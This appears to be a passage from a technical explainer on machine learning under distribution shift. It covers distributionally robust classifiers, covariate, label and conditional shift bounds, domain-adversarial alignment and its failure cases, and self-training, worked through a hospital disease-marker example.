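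Now suppose that a regional registry puts the share of ill patients at the test hospital at 30%. If a share $b$ of all patients are ill non-carriers, then $0.30-b$ are ill carriers, and the marker rule's error is

$$0.40-(0.30-b)+b=0.10+2b.$$

Since $b$ is at most 0.08, the error is at most 26%. The registry figure helps because the 36% came from a hospital where only 20% of patients are ill.

| Uncertainty set | Disease rate, carriers | Disease rate, others | Marker rule | Best predictor |
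|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.20 | 0–100% | 0–35% | 36% | 36%, marker rule |
| and 40% carriers | 30–80% | 0–13% | 36% | 28%, coin for carriers |
| and 30% ill | 55–75% | 0–13% | 26% | 26%, marker rule |

Using the test inputs to fix the share of carriers also raises the radius at which the robust predictor becomes a coin toss for every patient, from 0.34 to 0.42. At the radius of 0.40 that label shift requires, tossing a coin only for carriers certifies 48%, which is still a weak guarantee.

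### A Wasserstein ball with fixed inputs

Frogner and colleagues apply the same idea to continuous inputs. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution $Q'$ that meets three conditions:

$$W(Q',\hat P)\le r,\qquad Q'(x)=Q(x),\qquad l_k\le Q'(y=k)\le u_k\ \text{ for every label }k.$$

The first is the usual Wasserstein ball around the $n$ training records $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The second fixes the inputs, and the third restricts each label's frequency to an interval, which could come from a registry, for example. If the distance $d$ between any two different examples is 1, the ball is a total-variation ball and the set is the one in the hospital table.

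Finding the worst distribution in this set looks harder than before, since the condition on the inputs is really one condition for every possible input. The dual problem, which attaches a price to each condition, avoids this difficulty. Frogner and colleagues prove that the worst-case risk equals the minimum over these prices of

$$\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i+\sum_k(\bar\lambda_k u_k-\underline\lambda_k l_k)+\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\Bigl[\max_{i,k}\bigl\{\ell(h(x),k)-\gamma\,d((x,k),z_i)-\beta_i-\bar\lambda_k+\underline\lambda_k\bigr\}\Bigr].$$

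For each test input $x$, the adversary picks a label $k$ and a training record $z_i$ to match it with. The adversary's objective adds the loss and subtracts $\gamma$ times the distance between the labelled test input and the record. The multiplier $\beta_i$ ensures that every training record is used equally often, and the multipliers $\bar\lambda_k$ and $\underline\lambda_k$ keep the label frequencies within their intervals. In the ordinary Wasserstein problem, the adversary could also move the input anywhere. Here the inputs come from the test data, and the infinitely many conditions on them become an average over $x$.

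The certificate rises with the radius at rate $\gamma$. In the hospital example with 40% carriers, each additional percentage point of radius beyond 0.20 adds one point to the marker rule's certified error. If 30% of patients are known to be ill, it adds two points, because each additional ill non-carrier must be offset by a carrier who is healthy instead of ill, and the rule is wrong about both.

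Training minimises the expression over the predictor and the prices together, by stochastic gradient descent:

1. Draw a batch of unlabelled test inputs.
2. For each input, find the label and training record with the largest value inside the braces.
3. Change the predictor's parameters to reduce the loss for these labels.
4. Adjust the prices by their own gradients, and set $\gamma$ or any $\lambda$ that has become negative to zero.

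Step 2 searches all the training records, so the computation needed for each update grows in proportion to their number. Frogner and colleagues say this could be an obstacle for large labelled data sets.

If $Q$ lies in the set, the expression gives an upper bound on the test risk for any feasible dual variables. Better dual variables only tighten the bound, so the guarantee holds even if the optimisation hasn't finished. When $Q(x)$ is approximated with $m$ unlabelled inputs, the bound needs an extra sampling error term of order $1/\sqrt m$. A developer can calculate this bound but not check whether $r$ is large enough for the set to contain $Q$.

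### Results on 14 data sets

Frogner and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on 14 public two-class data sets. They drew a small labelled sample, calculated the distance from it to the full data set, and used this distance as the radius for both the ordinary ball and the narrowed set. This is the smallest radius for which the guarantee holds.

On all but one data set, the ordinary ball gave a classifier that assigned equal probability to both classes and a bound no better than chance, at every sample size tested, up to 1,000 labels. The narrowed set gave an informative classifier and a bound better than chance on every data set, at sample sizes where the ordinary ball gave neither. The bound became informative with fewer labelled examples when the exact label frequencies were known than when 95% confidence intervals for them were estimated from the labelled sample.

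In these experiments, however, the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution, and the distance between them arose because the labelled sample was small. The results therefore show that unlabelled data help with small samples, but provide little evidence about a real shift. The theory does cover shifts if the set contains $Q$, but a developer could not copy the whole procedure. The radius came from labels that nobody has for a new hospital, and confidence intervals from training labels are valid only if the label frequencies stay the same. With 10,000 records from the training hospital, the interval for the share of ill patients would be about 19% to 21%, which excludes all three possible test hospitals (30%, 22% and 60%).

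To choose the radius without test labels, Frogner and colleagues suggest taking the largest one at which the classifier is still reasonably confident. They suggest this because predictive performance on their data sets stayed flat as the radius grew above a minimum, until the classifier's confidence suddenly dropped. Below that minimum, which is 0.20 in the hospital example, no distribution meets all the conditions and the training objective falls without limit, so the developer will notice. In their experiments, requiring a median confidence of at least 0.7 on the unlabelled inputs often gave a radius large enough to cover the true distribution.

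We can try this rule on the two hospitals, using the forecasts that minimise the worst-case log loss when 40% of patients carry the marker. These forecasts give every carrier a disease risk of 50%. The other patients are the majority, so they determine the median confidence. Their forecast risk is $(r-0.12)/0.60$. Their confidence falls to 0.7 when this risk reaches 30%, so the rule selects a radius of 0.30. This radius covers covariate shift and the hidden difference in age but not label shift. The rule would select 0.30 in all three cases, because it depends on how large the radius can be before the median confidence falls below 0.7, not on the size of the shift.

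### An adversary who chooses only the labels

Sets of distributions need not be balls. Chen and Paschalidis describe a second kind, which contains every distribution with certain averages, and mention the criticism that it often leads to overly conservative solutions. In 2014, the year before Ziebart's AI safety grant, Liu and Ziebart, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, combined such a set with test inputs. They take the test inputs as given, so the adversary chooses only the probabilities of the labels, and these must reproduce certain averages from the training data. The predictor $\hat P$ and the adversary $\check P$ play the game

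$$\min_{\hat P}\max_{\check P}\;\sum_x q(x)\sum_y\check P(y\mid x)\bigl[-\log\hat P(y\mid x)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x p(x)\sum_y\check P(y\mid x)\,f(x,y)=c,$$

where $f$ is a list of features and $c$ contains their averages in the training data. For instance, one feature could record whether a patient is ill, and another whether an ill patient carries the marker. The constraint uses the training inputs while the loss uses the test inputs, and the same $\check P$ appears in both. The method therefore assumes covariate shift. Its robustness concerns what the training averages leave open about the label probabilities, which would be the same in both hospitals.

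The solution takes three steps. First, the order of the players can be swapped without changing the value of the game. Second, if the adversary moves first, the best forecast is $\check P$ itself, and its expected log loss is the entropy of the labels. The adversary therefore looks for the most uncertain labels, averaged over the test inputs, that still reproduce the training averages. Third, setting the derivative with respect to $\check P(y\mid x)$ to zero, with multipliers $\theta$ for the constraints, gives

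$$q(x)\log\check P(y\mid x)=p(x)\,\theta\cdot f(x,y)+\text{a term that does not depend on }y,$$

and after dividing by $q(x)$

$$\hat P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\theta\cdot f(x,y)\Bigr).$$

This is logistic regression with the score multiplied by the ratio of training to test probability, which is the inverse of the importance weight. Where training data are thin, the ratio is close to zero, so the forecast is close to uniform. This follows from the two sums above. Labels at an input that rarely occurs in training have almost no effect on the training averages, so the adversary is free to make them as uncertain as possible.

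Suppose the training hospital had published only its overall disease rate of 20%, without a breakdown by marker. Ordinary logistic regression would forecast 20% for everyone. The ratios are 0.5 for carriers and 1.33 for the others, and the robust forecasts are 35% and 16%, respectively. These forecasts still average 20% over the training patients, but the forecast is closer to 50% for carriers, who make up a larger share of patients at the test hospital than at the training hospital.

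If the developer has the breakdown, the averages fix the disease rates at 60% and 10%, and the robust forecast is the same as the ordinary one. The disease rates become uncertain again when the averages are uncertain. Suppose only 0.1% of 10,000 training patients carry the marker. Ill carriers are then about 0.06% of the records, and a sampling allowance of two standard errors is about 0.05 percentage points. Any disease rate above 10% among carriers is compatible with these data, so the robust forecast for them is 50%.

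To fit $\theta$, the algorithm repeatedly compares the averages in the training data with those that the current forecasts imply on the training inputs, and moves $\theta$ in the direction of the difference. It needs no test labels and, unlike importance weighting, does not multiply any training loss by a large number, but it needs the density ratio, which the developer still has to estimate. Liu and Ziebart also show that importance weighting is a special case of their game, in which an expert assumes that the reweighted training averages hold in the test distribution. Weaker assumptions give methods between the basic game and importance weighting, which reduce the uncertainty only in part of the input space.

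They tested the classifier on four public data sets, drawing training samples from a random part of the inputs and testing on unbiased samples. With log loss in bits, always forecasting 50% scores 1. The robust classifier did significantly better than that on all four data sets. Ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression did significantly worse on three of them, despite heavy regularisation, so their users would have been better off forecasting 50% every time. On the fourth, a set of nursery school applications, both beat the robust classifier because the patterns they extrapolated happened to hold. Covariate shift held by construction in all four tests, since the researchers chose training examples by their inputs alone.

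### Weights on both samples

Importance weighting has trouble with inputs that are common in the test data and rare in training, and Liu and Ziebart's classifier has the opposite problem. Where the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is very large, its forecasts can be overconfident, and elsewhere it may commit to very little. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two methods by giving a weight $\beta(x)$ to training examples and a weight $\alpha(x)$ to test inputs:

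$$\beta(x)=\min\Bigl(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},\,C\Bigr),\qquad\alpha(x)=\min\Bigl(C\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\,1\Bigr).$$

These weights satisfy $\alpha(x)q(x)=\beta(x)p(x)$ for every input, even if some test inputs never occur in training. A $\beta$-weighted training average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the $\alpha$-weighted test average. The uncertainty set contains all distributions that have the observed test inputs and whose $\alpha$-weighted feature averages lie within some tolerance of these estimates. Setting $\alpha=1$ everywhere gives importance weighting, and setting $\beta=1$ everywhere gives Liu and Ziebart's classifier.

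In the earlier example of the training hospital, only 0.1% of patients are carriers, and each would have an importance weight of 400 without a cap. A cap of $C=100$ gives them $\beta=100$ and $\alpha=1/4$. Capping alone biased the estimated error, but here the classifier makes up for the missing weight by being less confident about carriers. It multiplies each carrier's score by 1/4, so a score that would mean a 90% risk for another patient means a 63% risk for a carrier. The predicted label stays the same, because multiplying a score by a positive number does not change which label is more likely.

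If the cap is the largest importance weight divided by $\sqrt D$, the bound on the estimation error is as good as with $D$ times as many training records. In the example, $D$ is 16. The gain is limited, because the more precise estimate is of a test average in which carriers get only a quarter of their full weight, and the developer still has only about ten carriers to learn from.

When the densities are unknown, a version of kernel mean matching estimates both sets of weights at once. Segovia-Martín and colleagues then choose the $D$ with the lowest worst-case risk instead of using cross-validation. They set the tolerance to the smallest value for which some distribution meets the conditions. That keeps the problem solvable, but the tolerance may be too small to include the true distribution, so the worst-case risk is only an approximate bound.

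The version for 0-1 loss had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of 21 comparisons. Sixteen used artificially biased samples, and the other five used newsgroup messages from different periods. The improvement was largest on the newsgroup messages, where errors were 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 41% for ordinary kernel mean matching. An error of 40% is very high for a choice between two topics, so some of this improvement may be due to weak baselines. The comparison also leaves out unweighted training.

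### Allowing a limited conditional shift

Liu and Ziebart's classifier and double weighting rely on covariate shift. Frogner and colleagues' set does not, but its radius mixes the change in the inputs, which the developer can observe, with the change in the labels, which the developer cannot. It is clearer to separate the two. The developer first reweights the training data to match the test inputs and then allows the label probabilities to differ from the training hospital's by a limited amount. For the disease example, let

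$$s=\sum_x q(x)\,\bigl|Q(\text{disease}\mid x)-P(\text{disease}\mid x)\bigr|$$

be the average change in the disease rate over the test patients. If the rate in some group changes by 10 percentage points, any rule's error in that group changes by at most 10 points. The error of any rule therefore differs by at most $s$ from its error under covariate shift, and for the marker rule

$$R_Q(h)\le0.22+s.$$

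In the worst case, the disease rate is lower among carriers or higher among non-carriers. With $s=0$, the bound equals the exact error under covariate shift, and it grows smoothly as the developer relaxes that assumption by increasing $s$.

This also explains the 36% for the total-variation ball with fixed inputs. The ball allows conditional shift even though the change in the share of carriers already equals the full radius of 0.20. The disease rate among carriers can fall from 60% to 30%, and the rate among the others can rise from 10% to 13%. These changes give $s=0.4\times0.30+0.6\times0.033=0.14$, and $0.22+0.14=0.36$. A developer who chose a radius of 0.20 would have accepted this much conditional shift without deciding to.

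| Test hospital | $s$ | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0 | 22% | 22% |
| Hidden age difference | 0.08 | 30% | 30% |
| Label shift | 0.30 | 52% | 28% |

The bound is exact for the age difference, which only lowers the disease rate among carriers. It is loose for label shift, which raises the rate in both groups, because the rise among carriers makes the marker rule more accurate but the bound adds it to the error. From $s=0.28$ onwards, the set includes a hospital where half of the carriers and half of the others are ill, so the best robust predictor is again random guessing. Enlarging the set to cover label shift is therefore pointless, and the method is useful mainly to someone who expects covariate shift to hold roughly.

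### Setting the size of the conditional shift

The unlabelled test data do not determine $s$, so bounding it requires other information. A doctor may know enough to give ranges for the disease rate. If the rate is between 50% and 70% among the test hospital's carriers and between 5% and 15% among the others, then $s$ is at most $0.4\times0.10+0.6\times0.05=0.07$, and the marker rule's error is at most 29%. The developer can at least discuss these ranges with the doctor, which would be hard to do with a radius in Wasserstein distance.

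Labelled data from earlier hospitals are a firmer basis for choosing $s$. The manufacturer with 19 such hospitals can calculate $s$ for each one, using that hospital's marker results, and take the largest value, as it would for the radius of a ball. Unlike the radius, $s$ does not have to allow for changes that the manufacturer can see in the inputs.

With several training sites, one can also do without $s$ and describe the possible label probabilities directly. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the label probabilities $\hat P_1,\dots,\hat P_K$ at each of $K$ sites and assume that those of the test distribution are a mixture of them. Their set contains every $Q'$ with

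$$Q'(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^K b_k\hat P_k(y\mid x),\qquad\|b-\bar b\|\le\epsilon_2,\qquad W_\infty\bigl(Q'(x),\hat Q(x)\bigr)\le\epsilon_1.$$

The weights $b_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\bar b$ is a reference choice such as equal weights. The second radius, $\epsilon_1$, allows for errors in the test inputs when there are few of them. $W_\infty$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any single input may move, whereas the ordinary version limits the average distance.

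If the developer had training data from three hospitals whose disease rates matched those of the three possible test hospitals, the marker rule's error on the observed marker results would be between 22% and 30% for every mixture of the three. The certificate would be 30%, compared with 52% for a set that allows $s=0.30$ in any direction. This improvement depends on the new hospital resembling a mixture of the old ones.

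For each batch of test inputs, the training algorithm first moves the inputs' features by up to $\epsilon_1$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then increases the weights of the sites whose label probabilities the current model fits worst, and trains the model on the mixed label probabilities.

Kim and colleagues designed the method for several sites, but all their experiments use only one. They create ten artificial sites by drawing random subsamples, each a fifth the size of the training data. For the training hospital, each subsample would contain about 400 carriers, and the ten disease rates among carriers would range from roughly 56% to 64%. Mixtures of these rates account for sampling error, but they don't include the rates of 40% and 90% in the other two scenarios.

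The results are nevertheless strong. One task was to recognise handwritten digits after training on photographs of house numbers, with only ten unlabelled test images per digit. A model trained only on the house numbers reached 59.6% accuracy, the best competing method reached 66.8%, and the best version of the new method reached 91.3%. Accuracy also rose from 48.4% to 87.3% on birds shown against a background that suggested the wrong species group, but it stayed at only 7.5% on digits with misleading colours.

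Kim and colleagues chose both radii using labelled test images, ten for each class. In the digit task with ten unlabelled images per digit, they therefore used as many labelled test images for tuning as unlabelled ones for training. The competing methods had the same advantage. When the radii were chosen without test labels, accuracy was 85.1% on the digits and 83.3% on the birds, so most of the gain remained. The uncertainty set does not fully explain this success, because the test group in the bird experiment does not occur in the training data and no subsample can represent it. The results are therefore better evidence for the training procedure than for a guarantee.

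### Whether visible shift predicts hidden shift

Often there is only one training site and no expert willing to give a range. The size of the visible shift in the inputs would then be useful if it indicated the size of the hidden one. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested whether it does, using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they took the full results from the first but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the second, and predicted the effect measured at the second.

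Even after adjusting for these characteristics, prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the measured effect less than 95% of the time. They sometimes did worse than intervals that ignored the shift, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Conditional shift was therefore present even between laboratories that were trying to do the same thing.

Its size was predictable, however, once Jin and colleagues had put both shifts on a common scale. They measure the shift in $L$ input variables by

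$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{(\mathbb E_Q[x_j]-\mathbb E_P[x_j])^2}{\mathrm{Var}_P(x_j)}},$$

which is a typical difference between the sites in standard deviations. For a quantity of interest $\phi$, such as the outcome or a predictor's loss, the conditional shift is the part of the change that the inputs do not explain, again in standard deviations:

$$t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\bigl|\mathbb E_Q\bigl[\phi-\mathbb E_P[\phi\mid x]\bigr]\bigr|}{\mathrm{sd}_P\bigl(\phi-\mathbb E_P[\phi\mid x]\bigr)}.$$

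In most pairs of sites, $t_{Y\mid X}$ was smaller than $t_X$. Intervals based on the assumption $t_{Y\mid X}\le t_X$ reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals over a KL ball also reached 95% coverage but were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues set the ball's radius using data that a real user would not have. When results from earlier hypotheses at the same sites were available, using them to calibrate the ratio of the two shifts gave coverage close to 95% and intervals almost as short as those calibrated with the true ratio.

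At the test hospital, the share of carriers differs by 0.2, and the standard deviation of the marker in the training hospital is 0.4, so $t_X$ is 0.5. The part of the marker rule's loss that the marker does not explain has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.24+0.8\times0.09}=0.35$. If $t_{Y\mid X}$ is at most 0.5, the conditional shift adds at most 0.17 to the error, which gives

$$R_Q(h)\le0.22+0.17=0.39.$$

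This would cover the marker rule's error in all three possible hospitals, and the developer can calculate it from the training records and the marker results alone.

The theory behind the finding shows how far this figure can be trusted. Jin and colleagues model the difference between two sites as the sum of many small, independent, random changes that favour no direction. Under this model, observed and unobserved characteristics shift by similar amounts, so the observed ones indicate how large the changes are overall. In their experiments, part of the variation in $\phi$ comes from the random assignment of participants to treatments, which is the same at every site. This makes the conditional shift smaller than the covariate shift on average.

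Diagnoses are not assigned at random. If observed and unobserved characteristics together determine who is ill, the same model implies that, with large samples and many input variables, $t_{Y\mid X}$ stays below $t_X$ only about 68% of the time. With a single input variable the figure is 50%, because that variable may have shifted little by chance while the unobserved ones shifted a lot. The 39% is a plausible estimate of how bad things might be, but a weak guarantee. A hospital that records 30 characteristics of its patients can estimate the strength of the disturbance much better than a hospital that records only one.

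The finding does not contradict the WhyShift results, in which conditional shift caused most of the loss of accuracy on tabular data. A conditional shift that is small in standard deviations can still reduce accuracy more than a larger shift in the inputs, because a flexible model may predict well on new inputs as long as the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. Jin and colleagues report that the regularity disappears, or the intervals become much wider, without their standardisation.

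They also restrict their conclusions to settings like these replication projects, where the sites are meant to be alike and differ by accident. Their counterexample is a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged participants. A similar problem would arise if the test hospital had twice as many carriers because family doctors refer carriers with symptoms to it. The disease rate among its carriers could then be far above 60%, and the rise in carriers from 20% to 40% would not indicate how far.

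## Aligning features and training on the model's own labels

Density ratios and Wasserstein distances are hard to use for images and text, where inputs rarely repeat and distances between them may mean little, so most work on deep networks uses the test inputs in other ways. Alignment methods change the network's internal features until they have the same distribution on training and test inputs. Self-training has the network label the test inputs and then trains it on those labels.

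### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide the network into three parts. A feature extractor $g$ turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. A label head predicts the label from these features, and a domain classifier predicts from the same features whether the input came from $P$ or $Q$. Training looks for

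$$\min_{\text{extractor, head}}\;\max_{\text{domain classifier}}\;\bigl[L_{\text{label}}-\kappa\,L_{\text{domain}}\bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the average loss on the labelled training examples, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the domain classifier's loss on inputs from both distributions, and $\kappa$ sets how much alignment matters. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw some labelled training examples and some unlabelled test inputs, and compute their features.
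2. Change the label head to reduce the label loss.
3. Change the domain classifier to reduce the domain loss.
4. Change the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier lets standard software do all this in one pass. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so the same gradient that improves the domain classifier makes the features less useful to it.

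The method comes directly from the classical bound, in which the test error is at most the sum of the training error, the discrepancy and the joint error. The label loss reduces the training error and the domain loss reduces the discrepancy, but nothing in the objective controls the joint error. The estimated discrepancy falls to zero when the best domain classifier does no better than chance. Ganin and colleagues add that the domain classifier must be at least as flexible as the label head, since otherwise the head could respond to differences that the domain classifier cannot detect.

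In a demonstration by Ganin and colleagues, the training data form two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per label, and the test data are the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassifies some of the test points, while the domain-adversarial network classifies all training and test points correctly.

The domain classifier can be replaced with a kernel distance. The maximum mean discrepancy compares average features,

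$$\Bigl\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(g(x_i))-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(g(x'_j))\Bigr\|^2,$$

and the developer adds it to the label loss. Kernel mean matching minimises nearly the same expression, but it adjusts the weights of the training examples, whereas here the network $g$ changes. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applies this penalty, with a combination of several kernels, only to the last three layers of an image network. It keeps the first three layers fixed because they detect general patterns, and fine-tunes the two in between.

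### What alignment does to a single marker

In the hospital example, alignment removes all the useful information. Suppose the extractor outputs 1 with probability $a$ for carriers and $b$ for other patients, and 0 otherwise. The share of patients with output 1 is $0.2a+0.8b$ in the training hospital and $0.4a+0.6b$ in the test hospital. These shares are equal only if $a=b$, in which case the output is unrelated to the marker. Therefore, with perfectly aligned features, the best label head predicts that every patient is healthy.

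| Test hospital | Marker rule | After perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 22% | 30% |
| Label shift | 28% | 60% |
| Hidden age difference | 30% | 22% |

Alignment helps in the last row only because the marker happens to have become less informative there. A smaller $\kappa$ would avoid the loss of information, but the features would no longer be aligned. With scans, the network has more choice of features. It may be able to discard those that depend on the scanner and keep those that depend on the disease, but it won't necessarily do so.

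### Perfect alignment with every test label wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which alignment and training both succeed completely but the predictor is useless. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labelled 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labelled 1 below 3/2. Predicting 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes on either distribution, so the joint error is zero.

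Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every negative input and subtract 1 from every positive one. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can separate them. However, the training label is 1 in the upper half of this range, whereas the test label is 1 in the lower half. Whatever a label head predicts for a given feature value is wrong in exactly one of the two distributions, so

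$$R_P(h)+R_Q(h)=1\quad\text{for every }h.$$

A head with no training errors therefore misclassifies every test input. The classical bound still holds because the feature extractor has raised the joint error from 0 to 1. The extractor has also made the covariate shift assumption false for the features, although it holds for the original inputs.

An extractor that maps each test input $x$ to $2-x$ instead of $x-1$ would have worked. It aligns the features just as well and gives zero error on both the training and test data. A developer can't tell from the training labels and test inputs which extractor is right, and can only hope that the network's architecture and initialization favour it, as they apparently did for the rotated crescents.

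*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that assuming the best possible predictor uses aligned features is not enough to guarantee that a method will find it.

### When the label frequencies differ

In the example above, half of the inputs have each label in both distributions. If the label frequencies differ, alignment has a cost that no choice of extractor can avoid. Zhao and colleagues measure it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms it lies between 0 and 1. Let $d_Y$ be the square root of this divergence between the label frequencies of $P$ and $Q$, and $d_Z$ the same quantity for the features. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, then

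$$R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\ge\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2.$$

Better alignment makes $d_Z$ smaller and the lower limit higher. Using separate extractors for training and test inputs does not help.

Under label shift, 20% of patients are ill in the training hospital and 60% in the test hospital, so $d_Y^2$ is 0.125. With perfect alignment, the two error rates add up to at least 6%. A simpler argument gives a much higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the predictor classifies the same share of patients as ill in both. Its error rate in each hospital is at least the difference between this share and the true share, so the two error rates add up to at least $60\%-20\%=40\%$. A network that fitted the training hospital perfectly would misclassify at least 40% of the test patients, however informative the scans were.

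Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four transfers between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. Test accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then declined gradually while training accuracy kept improving. The lower bound gives reason to expect this decline, though the decline could have other causes.

### Aligning each label separately

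Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose a weaker goal. Their assumption, generalised label shift, is that the features of each label have the same distribution in training and test:

$$P(z\mid y)=Q(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every label }y,\qquad z=g(x).$$

Ordinary label shift is the special case in which $g$ leaves the input unchanged. The generalised version allows the inputs to look very different, as rendered images and photographs do. Unlike full alignment, it also permits a perfect predictor when label frequencies differ.

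The test features should then match the reweighted training features, $Q(z)=\sum_y w_yP(z,y)$, where $w_y$ is the importance weight of label $y$. The algorithm estimates these weights as in black-box shift estimation and constrains them to be non-negative. After each pass through the data, it averages the old and new estimates. It uses the weights in the domain loss, while the label loss gives every label equal total weight.

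If generalised label shift holds, the training and test errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate on any one label. In the hospital example under label shift, the marker already satisfies the condition, and the weights 3 and 0.5 make the share of carriers in the training data match the share in the test data. The marker rule misses 40% of ill patients, so the limit is 80%. The two errors add up to $16\%+28\%=44\%$.

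But the same weights also make the shares match under covariate shift, where the condition is false, so a perfect match doesn't prove that the condition holds. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a perfect match implies generalised label shift if each label occupies its own region of the feature space and these regions are the same for training and test data. This assumption rules out Zhao and colleagues' example, in which the two regions are swapped, but checking it would require test labels.

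Reweighting improved domain-adversarial training by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points on four standard image benchmarks with similar label frequencies. When the researchers removed 70% of the training images in half of the classes, the improvement was 5.6 to 9.3 points. On digit images with classes reduced in this way, ordinary domain-adversarial training reached 83.2% accuracy. Reweighting only the domain loss, with the true weights, raised this to 94.4%, while reweighting only the label loss gave 84.5%. This is good evidence that the problem was aligning unequal label frequencies. However, the reported accuracies are the best reached at any point in training, and a developer without test labels would not know when to stop training to reach them.

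### Self-training

In its basic form, self-training has four steps:

1. Train a model $h$ on the labelled training data.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label to each test input.
3. Keep the inputs for which its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 80%.
4. Train a new model on the pseudo-labels, often together with the original labelled data, and repeat from step 2.

Without the threshold and the labelled data, one round turns $h$ into

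$$h'=\arg\min_f\sum_{x}\ell\bigl(f(x),h(x)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the test inputs. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses hard pseudo-labels, which record only the model's final guess and not its confidence.

The new model can learn the old one's mistakes. Suppose the training hospital has 10,000 records and the test hospital supplies 10,000 marker results. The old model is 60% confident that a carrier is ill and 90% confident that any other patient is healthy. With a threshold of 80%, it discards the test hospital's carriers and labels the other 6,000 test patients as healthy. The combined data contain 14,000 non-carriers, of whom 800 are labelled ill, so the estimated disease risk for non-carriers falls from 10% to 5.7%. If the hospitals differ by label shift, the correct risk at the test hospital is 40%, and 2,400 of the 6,000 pseudo-labels are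 wrong. The confidence filter does not remove these errors, and the new model is more confident than the old one about the group in which they occur.

### When self-training can correct itself

Pseudo-labels are useful when the test inputs show where the boundary between the labels should be. One favourable case is a gradual shift. Suppose a laboratory device gives readings between 0 and 4 for healthy patients and between 6 and 10 for ill patients. Training places the cut-off at 5, the middle of the gap. The device then drifts until all its readings are 3 units too high, so healthy patients have readings from 3 to 7 and ill patients from 9 to 13. If the readings are spread evenly, the old cut-off labels half of the healthy patients as ill. A new model trained on these pseudo-labels fits them perfectly with the same cut-off of 5, and further rounds change nothing.

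Now suppose the hospital also has unlabelled readings from when the drift was 1 unit and from when it was 2. At 1 unit, the healthy values end at 5 and the ill ones start at 7, so the old cut-off makes no mistakes and retraining moves it to 6. The next two steps move it to 7 and 8, again with no wrong pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels stay correct as long as each step shifts the readings by no more than half the gap between the healthy and ill values.

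Gradual self-training applies the formula above to one set of unlabelled inputs after another. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) formalises it with a separate sample from every intermediate distribution. The method suits devices that age or populations that change slowly, if someone has kept the inputs in order. It is less suited to a shift between two hospitals, where there are usually no intermediate distributions to sample from.

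Another favourable case involves augmentations, which are random changes to an input that should not affect its label, such as cropping a photograph or altering its colours. The popular method FixMatch assigns a pseudo-label to a slightly altered image and trains the network to give the same label to a strongly altered version. Suppose small alterations connect ten images of the same kind of tumour, and seven of them have the correct pseudo-label. A network trained to label connected images alike will most easily learn the majority's label for all ten, which corrects the other three. If only three were correct, the same process would make all ten wrong.

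For this to work, small alterations must connect most inputs that share a label and hardly any that don't, and the first model must label most of each connected group correctly. A binary marker has no meaningful small alterations. Someone also has to know which alterations preserve the label. Changing the colours is probably harmless for recognising a car but may not be for diagnosing a rash.

### Pretraining on inputs from both distributions

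Unlabelled inputs can also help before the network learns the task. In self-supervised pretraining, the network solves an exercise whose answers come from the inputs themselves. Masked language modelling hides words in a text and trains the network to predict them. SwAV, a method for images, sorts image features into clusters and trains the network to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster. The developer can pretrain the network on inputs from both hospitals, then fine-tune it on the labelled training data.

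Pretraining uses no pseudo-labels from the task, so it cannot reinforce wrong diagnoses. It also doesn't force the two sets of features to have the same distribution, so the lower bound for aligned features doesn't apply. But the features learned from the exercise may not be useful for the diagnosis, and the label head may not work on the test inputs.

### Eight realistic shifts in WILDS

Most studies of these methods used shifts such as the change from photographs to sketches. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested them on shifts that occur in practice. (Percy Liang, who had received one of the 2015 AI safety grants, is a co-author.) They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets from the WILDS benchmark, whose test data come from new hospitals, countries, cameras or users, or concentrate on particular groups.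 They ran more than 600 experiments and tuned each method separately, using labelled data from a third distribution that differed from both training and test.

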